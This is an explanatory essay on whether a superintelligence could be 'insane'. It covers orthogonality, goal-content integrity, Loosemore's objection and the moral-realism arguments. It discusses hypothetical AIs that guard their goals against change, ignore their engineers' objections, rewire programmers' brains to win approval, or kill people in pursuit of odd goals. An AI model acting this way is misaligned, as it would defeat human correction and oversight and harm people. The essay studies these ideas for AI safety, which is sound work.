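# Could a superintelligence be insane? Misaligned goals, false beliefs and irrational reasoning

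## What "superintelligent", "irrational" and "insane" mean

A superintelligence is a mind, so far hypothetical, that greatly exceeds human beings at almost every kind of thinking. Whether such a mind could be insane depends partly on what "insane" means, because the word covers several different failures. A person may seem insane because they want something bizarre, or because they hold a false belief that no evidence changes. They may also make plans that don't make sense even given their own goals and beliefs, or act without any consistent pattern. Philosophers, psychiatrists and AI researchers each have terms for some of these failures, but the terms don't match exactly across fields.

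### Two definitions of superintelligence

In 1965, before "superintelligence" became the standard term, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defined superintelligence in two ways. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among them. He left open whether the mind runs on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific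 community.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote the later version, from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It defines a superintelligence as any mind whose cognitive performance is far above that of human beings "in virtually all domains of interest". Because the definition requires only "virtually all" domains, a mind could do worse than people in some domain and still qualify. The 2014 definition also omits the 1998 version's mention of wisdom, which matters to anyone who thinks that a wise mind could not have absurd goals.

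To define intelligence in general, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of human intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) and looked for what they had in common. The definitions shared the idea of an individual that deals with surroundings it does not fully know, learns as it goes, and succeeds to some degree at some goal, which the psychologists mostly left unspecified. Legg and Hutter summarized this as: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that perceives and acts, and an environment is any situation, task or problem it may face.

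A wide range of environments is central to this definition. Legg and Hutter point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played him, would be useless until engineers had substantially reworked it. In their mathematical version, agent and environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number for how good the agent's situation now is. An agent's intelligence is the total reward it can expect, summed over every environment that a computer program could describe, with simple environments counting for more than complex ones. The formula does not depend on how the agent works inside. *Universal Intelligence* defines only intelligence, but by extension a superintelligence is an agent that achieves goals far better than any human across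 that whole range. The definition is still discussed, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), a review of rival definitions, devotes a section to it.

The two definitions can classify the same mind differently. Bostrom's requires superiority in nearly every domain, while Legg and Hutter's adds up performance, so brilliance in most environments can outweigh failure in a few. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any such total is more than an artificial composite, because there are many possible goals and environments and no non-arbitrary way to weight them. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that is superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and that sometimes shows superhuman insight and makes mistakes few people would make within the same domain. Under either definition, a superintelligent mind can still be fallible, and neither definition specifies how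 large its blind spots may be.

### Three kinds of rationality

Epistemic rationality is forming and revising beliefs as the evidence warrants. Instrumental rationality is choosing actions that serve one's goals, given one's beliefs. A person can have either without the other. Suppose a scientist knows what cigarettes do and wants above all to live long, but smokes anyway. Her beliefs about smoking are epistemically rational, but her choice to smoke is instrumentally irrational. A man who believes without evidence that his neighbour is a spy, and takes sensible precautions against spies, has the opposite problem.

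Neither kind of rationality is the same as being right or getting what one wants. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. A questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note by answering "yes" and loses it by answering "no". After a dozen rounds, any intelligent player has settled on "yes". But the questioner has privately decided to shoot anyone who answers "yes" in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern might say "no" and live, but "yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the player could know. So a false belief or a disastrous act doesn't by itself show that someone is irrational. That depends on what evidence they had and how they used it.

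Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, equates intelligence with "something like instrumental rationality", which he explains as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Prediction requires accurate beliefs, so his term covers much of what other writers call epistemic rationality. A narrower sense that excludes the accuracy of beliefs is more useful for classifying kinds of insanity, because it separates bad beliefs from bad plans.

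Both kinds of rationality take an agent's final goals for granted. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Most people want money for what it buys, so money is not a final goal for them, but the absence of pain probably is. Philosophers disagree about whether a final goal can itself be unreasonable. The view that it can is called the rationality of ends.

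The standard example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Bostrom quotes. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about what he will feel on a future Tuesday. He always chooses great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. When the day comes, he minds the suffering as much as anyone would. His indifference, in Parfit's words, "is a bare fact" about him, and he need not have miscounted the days or forgotten that it will hurt. Parfit held that such a preference is still irrational. Someone who denies that ends can be rational or irrational would call it merely peculiar, and would add that evidence cannot refute a preference.

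Bostrom takes no side, and says only that the man is not necessarily unintelligent, since he could predict and plan flawlessly. Bostrom therefore framed his orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, as a thesis about intelligence rather than rationality, which some philosophers think requires more.

### Delusion and insanity

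Psychiatry has two official definitions of delusions, or fixed false beliefs. Both appear in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the reference work that American psychiatrists use. Its glossary, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reproduces it, describes a delusion as a "false belief based on incorrect inference about external reality" that a person holds firmly despite what almost everyone else believes and despite obvious proof to the contrary. A belief that other members of the person's culture ordinarily accept, such as an article of religious faith, does not count. A false belief that involves a value judgement counts only if the judgement is "so extreme as to defy credibility".

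The manual's fifth edition kept that glossary entry and added a shorter description of delusions, in its chapter on psychotic disorders, as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". *Delusions in DSM 5* (2013), a post on a blog about the philosophy of delusion, sets the older wording beside the newer one, which omits the word "false". Under the newer wording, a man could be deluded in believing that his wife is unfaithful even if she happens to be, as long as no evidence could have changed his mind.

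Both wordings cover the clearest case, a false belief that someone holds fixed despite strong contrary evidence. "Delusion" in this sense can apply to a machine as well as a person, although the clause about culture has no obvious equivalent for a machine. It can apply partly because the psychiatric definitions do not refer to any mechanism in the brain. *What Makes a Belief Delusional?* (Bortolotti, Gunn and Sullivan-Bissett) attributes this omission to the lack of consensus on what causes delusions. It sorts the proposed defining features into epistemic ones, such as poor support from evidence, and psychological ones, such as harm to the person's functioning. The core sense above is purely epistemic, but not everyone accepts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the open questions whether delusions are irrational and whether they are beliefs at all.

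People use "insanity" loosely in conversation, and courts use it in deciding criminal responsibility, but it is not a diagnosis. A position statement in the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Official Actions* supports the insanity defence as part of criminal law, but uses the term "serious mental disorders" for the medical conditions involved. The question of whether a superintelligence could be insane therefore uses the everyday sense of the word, which does not distinguish a strange goal from a delusion or a senseless plan.

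### Four ways to shut off a city's water

Suppose an AI runs a large city's water supply, and its makers intended it to keep the residents safe. The water is clean, and every test confirms it. One morning the AI closes the main valves and the taps run dry. Here are four agents that might have done this.

Agent A wants the city emptied as a final goal, meaning that it wants this for its own sake. It knows that the water is clean and that people cannot stay for long in a city without water, so closing the valves is a good way to empty it. A is misaligned, meaning that its final goals differ from the ones its makers intended, but neither its beliefs nor its plans are mistaken. Whether A is irrational depends entirely on whether a final goal can be irrational.

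Agent B wants people to be safe, as its makers hoped, but it is convinced that the water is poisoned, so it closes the valves. When engineers bring it a clean sample, B concludes that someone swapped the bottles. When they test the tap water while B watches through a camera, B decides that the test cannot detect the poison. B's goal is fine, and closing the valves would be right if the water really were poisoned. The failure is epistemic, and by the definition above B is deluded. If the sensors had been faulty in a way that B could not have discovered, closing the valves would have been an honest error, like answering "yes" in the thirteenth round.

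Agent C wants people safe and knows that the water is clean, but it closes the valves anyway. This is a failure of instrumental rationality, because the plan does not follow from C's goal and beliefs, and there is no hidden premise, such as a burst main or an approaching flood, that would make sense of it.

Agent D is incoherent, meaning that no single consistent goal or set of beliefs explains what it does. Given identical instructions and sensor readings, it closes the valves on one run, as if the residents' safety required dry taps, and leaves them open on the next, as if their safety required running ones. An agent can vary its actions without being incoherent. Legg and Hutter explicitly allow an agent to choose its actions by chance, and a driver can sensibly toss a coin between two equally quick routes, but D does not rank its options as equal.

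Three technical terms make these descriptions more precise. A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns before it sees any evidence. B's prior includes the probability that the water is poisoned and that any test that finds it safe is worthless. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in every situation it may meet. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines it formally as a function from each possible history of actions and perceptions to the next action. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it, so A's gives an empty city a higher number than a full one.

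The question of whether a superintelligence could be insane can now be divided into three. Can it have goals that look mad, like A's? Can it hold fixed false beliefs, like B's? Can it be broadly incoherent, with plans that don't follow from its goals and beliefs, like C's, or conduct that changes for no reason, like D's? The word "broadly" matters because the definitions already allow occasional lapses. Bostrom remarks that an agent could be superintelligent without having full instrumental rationality in every domain. A mind that planned badly only about water pipes might still greatly exceed human performance in virtually everything else. It is much less clear that a mind could plan like C or waver like D in most of what it did and still exceed human performance in any area where planning matters.

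## Strange goals in a sound reasoner

Agent A, which shut off a city's water because it wanted the city empty, had accurate beliefs and a workable plan. Many people would still call it mad for wanting that. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic reason for denying that such a desire is a fault of reasoning. He held that a man could prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without going against reason. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes this line and applies it to machines. Someone with this preference may know what the end of the world would involve and simply mind the scratch more. Evidence could correct him if he believed that the scratch would kill him, but the preference itself involves no factual mistake.

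Hume also complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the change. "It is sunny outside" implies nothing about whether to go out until someone adds a premise such as "it is better to be warm than cold". Whether an "ought" can ever follow from an "is" alone remains a hard question, but the argument about machines doesn't depend on the answer. As Arbital notes, it requires only the weaker claim that some questions are plainly factual, and an agent can answer them by observation and calculation without first deciding what is good.

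### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom illustrates the orthogonality thesis with a graph that has intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. More or less every point on it represents a possible agent. A superintelligence's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with one of these simple goals than one with human values.

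The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very unintelligent system may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, says the thesis "taken literally, is false" because of cases like these. His *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) therefore defends a restricted version. It excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to look up each time the agent checks it. Armstrong claims that a highly intelligent agent can exist with more or less any other final goal, however silly or horrible.

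Bostrom's thesis fits well with another idea that goes back to Hume, that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If that is right, a mind could learn every fact without acquiring any particular motive. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might be highly intelligent without having them. Someone might also build a powerful system so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires. Moral realists and Kantians have further objections, which depend on whether intelligence includes judging one's own goals.

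Arbital separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. Both apply only to tractable goals, which an agent could feasibly work out how to achieve. This excludes impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Making paperclips is tractable, so according to the weak form, at least one possible mind pursues paperclips effectively. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated, because wanting paperclips adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to make them.

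The strong form matters more to the question of insanity. Even if the weak form is true, a paperclip-making superintelligence might be brilliant in most respects but able to keep its goal only by misunderstanding itself in some elaborate way. If the strong form is true, its thinking need not be flawed at all.

### The argument from paid paperclips

The main argument for the strong form begins with people. Suppose that rich aliens credibly offer a million dollars for every paperclip that anyone makes. The argument then runs as follows:

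1. People who received this offer could work out how to make an enormous number of paperclips.
2. To do so, they would need to answer two questions: how many paperclips would result from a given policy, and how can one find a policy that results in a lot of them?
3. Both questions are factual. The answers depend on things like steel, energy and factories, and they don't change with the motives of whoever is asking.
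4. So an agent that is just as good at answering factual questions, but wants paperclips for their own sake, can answer these two equally well.

An agent's utility function U might be the number of paperclips in an outcome. The agent predicts the expected value of U under each policy it considers, and looks for a policy that makes this value high. If U were the number of happy people instead, the agent would still have to predict consequences and search among policies. One goal may be harder to achieve than the other, but the procedure does not favour a goal for being sensible.

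Keeping their ordinary motives would not give paid people an advantage. They would still eat and rest, and some would study physics out of curiosity, but people who valued paperclips above all else would also do whatever helped them make paperclips. They would harvest food, for example, since starving people make no paperclips. Arbital makes the same argument about curiosity. If someone can see that a paperclip maximiser would be worse off for ignoring electromagnetism, an agent at least as intelligent would see this too, and would study electromagnetism to get more paperclips. It could also choose which experiments to run by judging which are most likely to help.

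The argument is most open to challenge where it moves from the paid person to the agent that simply wants paperclips. A paid person can think paperclips are pointless and still make them, because she wants the money. An agent with no further reason for making them might have to avoid noticing how pointless they are. If it could do this only through some defect in its ability to reflect, the defect might also limit its intelligence. Arbital accepts that this would make the strong form of the thesis false. Defenders of the thesis reply that "pointless" is a judgement by some standard, such as whether a thing makes anyone's life better, so the agent has nothing to avoid noticing. It can predict in detail how people would apply that standard and still choose its own actions by how many paperclips they produce.

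Armstrong adds that the thesis is hard to deny because of what denying it implies. Someone who thinks that no efficient agent could have a certain goal must also believe that a human society with a million years, vast resources and the strongest motives would fail to design such an agent. They must believe that the society could not produce one by training an AI with rewards or by letting one evolve, and that it could not even organise itself to pursue the goal efficiently, since a well-organised society would count as an efficient agent. Armstrong finds this last claim especially implausible given what we know about human nature, and people do organise themselves efficiently around goals that outsiders find absurd.

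If a superintelligence could want only paperclips, a sceptic might ask, could one also believe that 2 + 2 = 5? The comparison weakens one popular argument for orthogonality, that the range of possible minds is so vast that some of them must want paperclips. By the same reasoning, some must believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and we would expect that belief to hamper them. But the argument from paid paperclips doesn't carry over to arithmetic. An engineer who believes that 2 + 2 = 5 will miscalculate loads and costs, and will do worse at almost everything she attempts, including making paperclips. Wanting paperclips doesn't interfere with her other thinking in this way, which is a good reason to treat strange final goals separately from false beliefs.

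### Gandhi and the murder pill

The usual argument that a mind that started out with an absurd goal would keep it after thinking about it is a thought experiment about Gandhi, which Arbital sets out. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people. He predicts that if he takes it, he will murder people. He thinks that would be terrible, so he refuses the pill.

Like Gandhi, a paperclip maximiser would judge a change to its goals by the goals it has now. If it considered rewriting itself to care about the welfare of living beings, it would predict that its future self would make fewer paperclips. It would count that as a worse outcome and leave its goal alone. More intelligence makes an agent better at foreseeing the effects of such a change, and so better at refusing it.

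Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity, and he lists situations in which it fails. An agent might decide to value keeping promises for its own sake, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it in a bargain. It might have a final goal about its own character, such as becoming compassionate. It might delete a part of its utility function that is unlikely ever to matter enough to justify the storage it takes up. In each case the agent's existing goals give it a reason to change, so the change fits the logic of the Gandhi example. People often let their values drift without any such reason, and Bostrom suggests this may be because we don't know precisely what our values are.

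This reasoning does not protect false beliefs in the same way. A man who thinks the sky is green would refuse a pill that made him believe it was blue, because he would expect to end up mistaken. But he has a reason to look up, since he wants his belief to match the sky. A paperclip maximiser has no similar reason to let its final goal depend on its sensor readings, because it would not expect this to produce more paperclips.

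The argument assumes that the agent controls its own goals and understands what would happen if it changed them. A cruder system could lose its goal by accident, or its makers could retrain it. The Gandhi example shows that good reasoning would not lead the agent to abandon a final goal of the ordinary kind simply because the goal is strange.

### Possible agents and likely ones

These arguments support a claim about which agents could exist. Bostrom says that most combinations of intelligence and final goal are logically possible, but that this does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. The thesis applies equally to kind superintelligences and paperclip maximisers, and does not establish how likely either is.

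It also doesn't apply to every design. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run, pursues whatever reward signal someone plugs into it. Armstrong takes this as evidence that, in theory at least, great intelligence can serve almost any measurable goal. But AIXI's goals concern only its sensory input. Arbital points out that it would be difficult to modify even the scaled-down version of AIXI to pursue creating large diamonds in the outside world rather than receiving signals that report them.

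Armstrong is more cautious about AIs that people could actually build, and claims only to have made the thesis more likely for them, not to have proved it. He observes that people's goals have varied enormously, from those of religious saints to those of serial killers and conceptual artists. If we can build human-level AI at all, he thinks, we could probably build one with any goal that some person has had. But the team that builds the first such AIs will use particular methods and will probably aim at a narrow range of goals. For that team, Armstrong says, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals, so they will have to take care over the goals as well.

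The AI researcher Paul Christiano has doubts about the orthogonality thesis. He thinks there is a significant chance, though it's not the most likely outcome, that only some goals can remain stable in a powerful AI with limited computing power. Human-friendly goals might not be among them. One possible reason is that engineers can check an AI's performance on goals about its own sensory data much more easily than on goals about the wider world. In the discussion below the Arbital article, Christiano also suggests that systems that only want to reproduce and extend their influence might have a fundamental advantage over others. He adds that most plausible ways for the thesis to fail would be bad news. So even if the thesis is false, a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily have goals that are sane by human standards.

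### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, thinks the best-known stories about mad superintelligences don't make sense. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) is named after a scenario in which an AI tasked with maximising human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip. In a similar story, an AI rewires people's brains so that they are happiest when sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore says that if a person seriously proposed this as the best route to universal happiness, most of us would question their sanity. He finds it odd that anyone would call an AI superintelligent for making the same proposal.

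Loosemore's argument is about consistency, and he insists that it doesn't assume the AI shares human morals. Any intelligent machine would know that its own reasoning is fallible, because its more abstract concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong, and it sometimes has to cut a search short for lack of time. If the engineers tell it that the drip plan results from a design error and that nobody wants it, and it goes ahead anyway, he argues that it must be treating its conclusions as beyond question. He calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and regards it as a contradiction at the centre of the machine's design, since the machine knows that it makes mistakes.

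*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an expanded version that Loosemore posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that if the AI ignores overwhelming evidence that it is wrong about the drip, there is no reason to think it does so only this once. It would probably have been making the same kind of mistake throughout its development. Loosemore argues that a machine that had done that could never have learned enough to become superintelligent.

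This is a good argument about an AI whose final goal really is to give people the happiness they want. If such an AI keeps believing that the drip does this while billions of people tell it otherwise, it is ignoring the best available evidence about its own goal. An AI that treated evidence this way in general would be bad at chemistry and worse at strategy. It would resemble Agent B, which thinks the water is poisoned and every clean test is a trick.

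### Knowing what people meant and caring about it

Loosemore's critics replied that the AI in the story doesn't have to be like that. In the comments on the LessWrong version, one of them imagined programmers who try to write benevolence into an AI and end up with a rule labelled B001. The AI becomes superintelligent and realises that B001 is not what people mean by benevolence. It understands the programmers' intention, perhaps better than they do, but has no reason to switch to the correct rule because it wants to maximise B001.

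Another commenter applied this to Loosemore's claim that the errors would spread. Most reasoning errors hinder an agent whatever its goal is. But if an agent has the wrong final goal and everything else about it works well, it will achieve that goal efficiently. The same commenter observed that an AI can be uncertain about mathematics and every fact in the world without being uncertain about its final goal.

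Loosemore responded that the first critic had assumed the point in dispute. Loosemore had used "benevolence" in its ordinary sense, and he had set out to examine the gap between that sense and whatever the code contains. In his view, nobody could settle the matter by declaring that the AI "correctly" counts forcing people as benevolent. He also said that he was targeting scenarios in which the designers do their best to give the AI good motives and it turns on people anyway. He thought a case in which they never tried to give it empathy was as uninteresting as a bridge whose designers never tried to make it bear a person's weight.

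This rejoinder is partly right. The story about the jars is about a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence". If the machine is benevolent, forcing people into jars is a gross blunder, and Loosemore is right to ask how a superintelligence could make it. But designers with good intentions can still fail, and the AI may end up with a different goal, such as a high level of measured pleasure.

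In that case, Loosemore has no contradiction to point to. The engineers' protest could be evidence that the drip won't produce pleasure, and a sensible machine would take that seriously. The protest is also evidence that they never meant to ask for this. The machine can accept that completely and still have no reason to stop, because its goal concerns pleasure and not what anyone meant. Loosemore himself writes that the scenarios make sense only if the machine answers the engineers with "I don't care". An agent can say that without claiming to be infallible. And since the machine hasn't ignored any evidence, it has no bad habit that could spread to the rest of its thinking.

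The same distinction applies to an earlier dispute that Loosemore discusses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined an AI that learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling faces and later fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Bill Hibbard objected that an AI able to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. It could, but in Yudkowsky's example the part of the system that decides what to aim for gives both a high score, and the AI's ability to tell them apart does not change that score.

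Loosemore's most practical suggestion is that designers should make the AI check its plans with people before acting. Yudkowsky had thought this a very good idea, but he warned that an AI whose goal was to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why it would rewire them before asking whether they minded. It might do so if approval is just an outcome it tries to maximise, since rewiring is one way to get approval. But if the AI must not carry out any plan until people have agreed to it, rewiring them first breaks the rule. In his replies on LessWrong, Loosemore described this stricter kind of check, in which the AI consults everyone and stops if anyone objects to being forced. A commenter pointed out that the designers would still have to make sure the AI didn't win agreement by manipulation. A check like this could make an AI much safer,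 but the designers would have to build it in correctly, because the AI's intelligence alone would not produce it.

### Would a capable system misread its instructions?

Loosemore blamed the mad-AI stories on the assumption that an AI reasons with explicit logical statements and takes its goals from a few of them. He expected systems built more like brains, in which many weak influences shape each decision, to take context into account and to be much less likely to pursue one badly worded goal to extremes. Language models are not the systems he described, but they have made a similar criticism more pressing.

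The philosopher David Thorstad makes this criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026). He discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone on Earth tumours, because this is the fastest way to run medical trials. Thorstad thinks such a disaster is easy to imagine if engineers must write the goal into the machine as a simple formula. But he sees no reason to assume that a superintelligence would have such a primitive understanding of instructions or morality.

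To illustrate the point, Thorstad told GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that he calls "far from the best", to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused, saying that its purpose would be to save lives and end suffering. He also asked GPT-4o about a game-playing AI from an earlier experiment, which had learned in training to collect keys and open chests. When researchers put that AI in a place with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. GPT-4o explained why that would be a mistake.

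These conversations are decent evidence that a language model can understand what people mean by a loosely worded request, and newer models very probably could too. The conversations are much weaker evidence about what a system would do if it had the power to act, because describing the right action requires only knowledge of what people want. An indifferent superintelligence would also have that knowledge and could give the same answer. Thorstad, citing other philosophers, makes the stronger claim that language models' moral understanding makes them much less prone to exploit badly worded goals. But understanding can have this effect only in a system that tends to act on its understanding of what people meant, and training has to produce that tendency.

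People disagree about whether AI safety researchers ever expected an AI to misunderstand what people want. Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* presents the dispute as an imaginary exchange. One side recalls Yudkowsky's story of a genie that, when someone wishes for their mother to be out of a building, throws her out of it. This side argues that language models have turned out to be fairly safe genies that do what people intend, so MIRI should change its mind. Barnett's imagined MIRI researchers answer that they were always worried about getting an AI to care about human values, not to understand them. Barnett accepts the distinction, but concludes that human values have proved easier to specify than many people expected, since a language model can already judge outcomes by them fairly well.

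Misreading a request and being indifferent to it can lead to the same disaster. An AI that misreads a request wants to do what people meant but has a false belief about what that was, so it might put everyone on a drip because it thinks they asked for that. An indifferent AI understands the request, but might do the same thing because it wants something other than what they asked for. If people explain the request again, the AI that misread it will change its plan, unless it is also deluded. The indifferent AI already knew what they meant, so the explanation gives it no reason to change. Greater intelligence should make misreading rarer, which is what Thorstad and Loosemore have in mind, but it only makes an indifferent AI better at pursuing the goal it already has.

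## Whether intelligence includes judging one's own goals

Bostrom and Armstrong understand intelligence as skill at prediction and planning, which can serve a silly goal as well as a sensible one. Many philosophers think that reasoning well also involves asking whether one's goals are worth having, and that some goals are so absurd that anyone who thought about them clearly would give them up. If these philosophers are right, a superintelligence that wanted only to make paperclips would have a defect in its reasoning, however good it was at making them.

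### What is wrong with ignoring Tuesdays

Parfit imagined a man who does not care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, and this indifference is the best-known candidate for an irrational goal. The man makes no factual mistake and his plans get him what he prefers, so if he is irrational, the preference itself must be irrational.

The philosopher Richard Chappell says the fault is arbitrariness. An hour of agony hurts as much on a Tuesday as on a Wednesday, so a man who dreads only the Wednesday agony fails to treat like cases alike. Chappell (2007), in *Examples of Irrational Desires*, compares him with another of Parfit's characters, the Within-a-Mile Altruist, who cares about people less than a mile away but not about people in the same trouble a few steps further off.

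*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) suggests that if some final goals are irrational, making paperclips at the expense of beings that can feel may be another example, and a rational superintelligence wouldn't have that goal. But Parfit's man makes an arbitrary exception to his concern about his own pain, whereas a paperclip maximiser values every paperclip equally on every day of the week. A critic can still object that it cares about the wrong thing when it prefers paperclips to human lives, but that is harder to prove than inconsistency.

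Sharon Street, in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), argued that even the preference about Tuesdays looks different once the person's life is described in detail. One of her characters, Hortense, is indifferent to Tuesdays only while they are in the future. In Petersen's retelling, Hortense schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic, but knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel. To get what she now prefers, she has to stop herself from cancelling, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the appointment, and her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plan. Street describes Hortense as a person at war with herself, and finds it more natural to say that two agents share her body. Hortense could avoid this conflict by paying for the anaesthetic, but then she would behave like everyone else.

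Street's other character, Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday pain all the time, including on Tuesdays. Because of some bizarre evolutionary history, he feels detached from pain every Tuesday, as a Buddhist monk might from the heat of burning coals. Tuesday pain doesn't distress him, so it makes sense for him to schedule painful things for that day. Indy is peculiar, but it's hard to find a mistake in what he does.

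Chappell (2009) objects in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* that Indy isn't indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he would one day notice that pain had stopped bothering him, and infer that it was Tuesday. His preference therefore depends on how the pain feels rather than on which day it is. To isolate the preference that Parfit had in mind, Chappell imagines that Indy must choose when a machine will make him suffer. On Tuesday it would give him the full experience of intense suffering, if necessary after convincing him that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself. On Wednesday it would give him only moderate suffering. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday suffering after all, but if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

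Chappell is right that Indy seems sane largely because he suffers less on Tuesdays. But a man who chose the Tuesday torture would not have contradicted himself or failed to foresee anything. Chappell calls this man irrational but acknowledges that the judgment rests on intuition. Someone who denies that goals can be irrational may share that intuition and attribute it to the man's strangeness.

Hortense's problem makes her less effective, which matters more for a powerful machine. Petersen points out that she seems to change her final goals twice a week, which violates the goal-content integrity that Bostrom expects of a superintelligence. This casts some doubt on Bostrom's view that Parfit's man could be a flawless instrumental reasoner. But a machine that could edit its own goals might solve the problem on a Monday by removing the concern that its Tuesday self would feel. It would judge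 the change by its current goals, just as Gandhi judges the murder pill. Its preference would then be consistent, though most people would still call it crazy.

### The argument from moral truth

A more general argument doesn't depend on any particular strange preference:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks about them.
2. A superintelligence would discover these truths.
3. Anyone who grasps a moral truth wants to act on it.
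4. So a superintelligence would act morally.

Moral realism is the claim that moral truths exist, and moral internalism is the claim that grasping them brings motivation to act on them. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that philosophers dispute every part of it (*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, 2021).

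Moral anti-realists reject the first premise, and Häggström himself is sceptical of it. Moral sceptics think nobody can know moral truths even if there are some, so they reject the second. Externalists reject the third because they think a person can know what is right and not care. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism. About 41% favoured internalism and about 45% externalism. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) reports these figures and adds that realists are more likely than others to be externalists. The argument needs both realism and internalism, and probably fewer philosophers hold both than the separate figures suggest.

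Even if all the premises are true, acting morally might not mean sparing people. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example, in which the moral truth is that only pleasure matters. A superintelligence that cared about this truth would have reason to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement for this, so it would kill us. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which it would leave the Milky Way to us and convert almost everything else. Many people would think either machine insane, although by this argument it would be responding correctly to moral truth.

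Dung grants all three premises for the sake of argument and still denies that they rule out a murderous superintelligence. He also accepts a strong form of internalism, on which anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Many internalists say this only of people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and allow that other motives can outweigh the moral one. These weaker views would make the argument easier to resist, since a machine might not be psychologically normal.

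Dung's reply relies on amoralists, people who understand ethics very well in theory but feel no inclination to act on it. An amoralist could be a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist. They say that she isn't making genuine moral judgements, because she lacks the relevant concepts or uses the words without fully meaning them. They can say the same of a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism therefore allows that such a machine could exist, though it implies that the machine was not sincere.

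The problem is then the premise that a superintelligence would discover moral truths. If this only means that it could answer moral questions as well as any philosopher, we should expect it to succeed, but it might not care about the answers. If it means that it would make sincere moral judgements, and these require motivation, intelligence may not be enough. The argument only works if intelligence guarantees a kind of moral understanding that also motivates. Defining moral judgement to include motivation doesn't show that such understanding exists.

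There are also empirical reasons to connect intelligence with morality. In a summary of his paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This is weak evidence about machines, because those scientists had human emotions and upbringings as well as great intelligence. Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's more specific suggestion that the capacities to respond to evidence and to moral considerations may have a common root. If they do, removing an AI's moral responsiveness could seriously damage its ability to solve problems.

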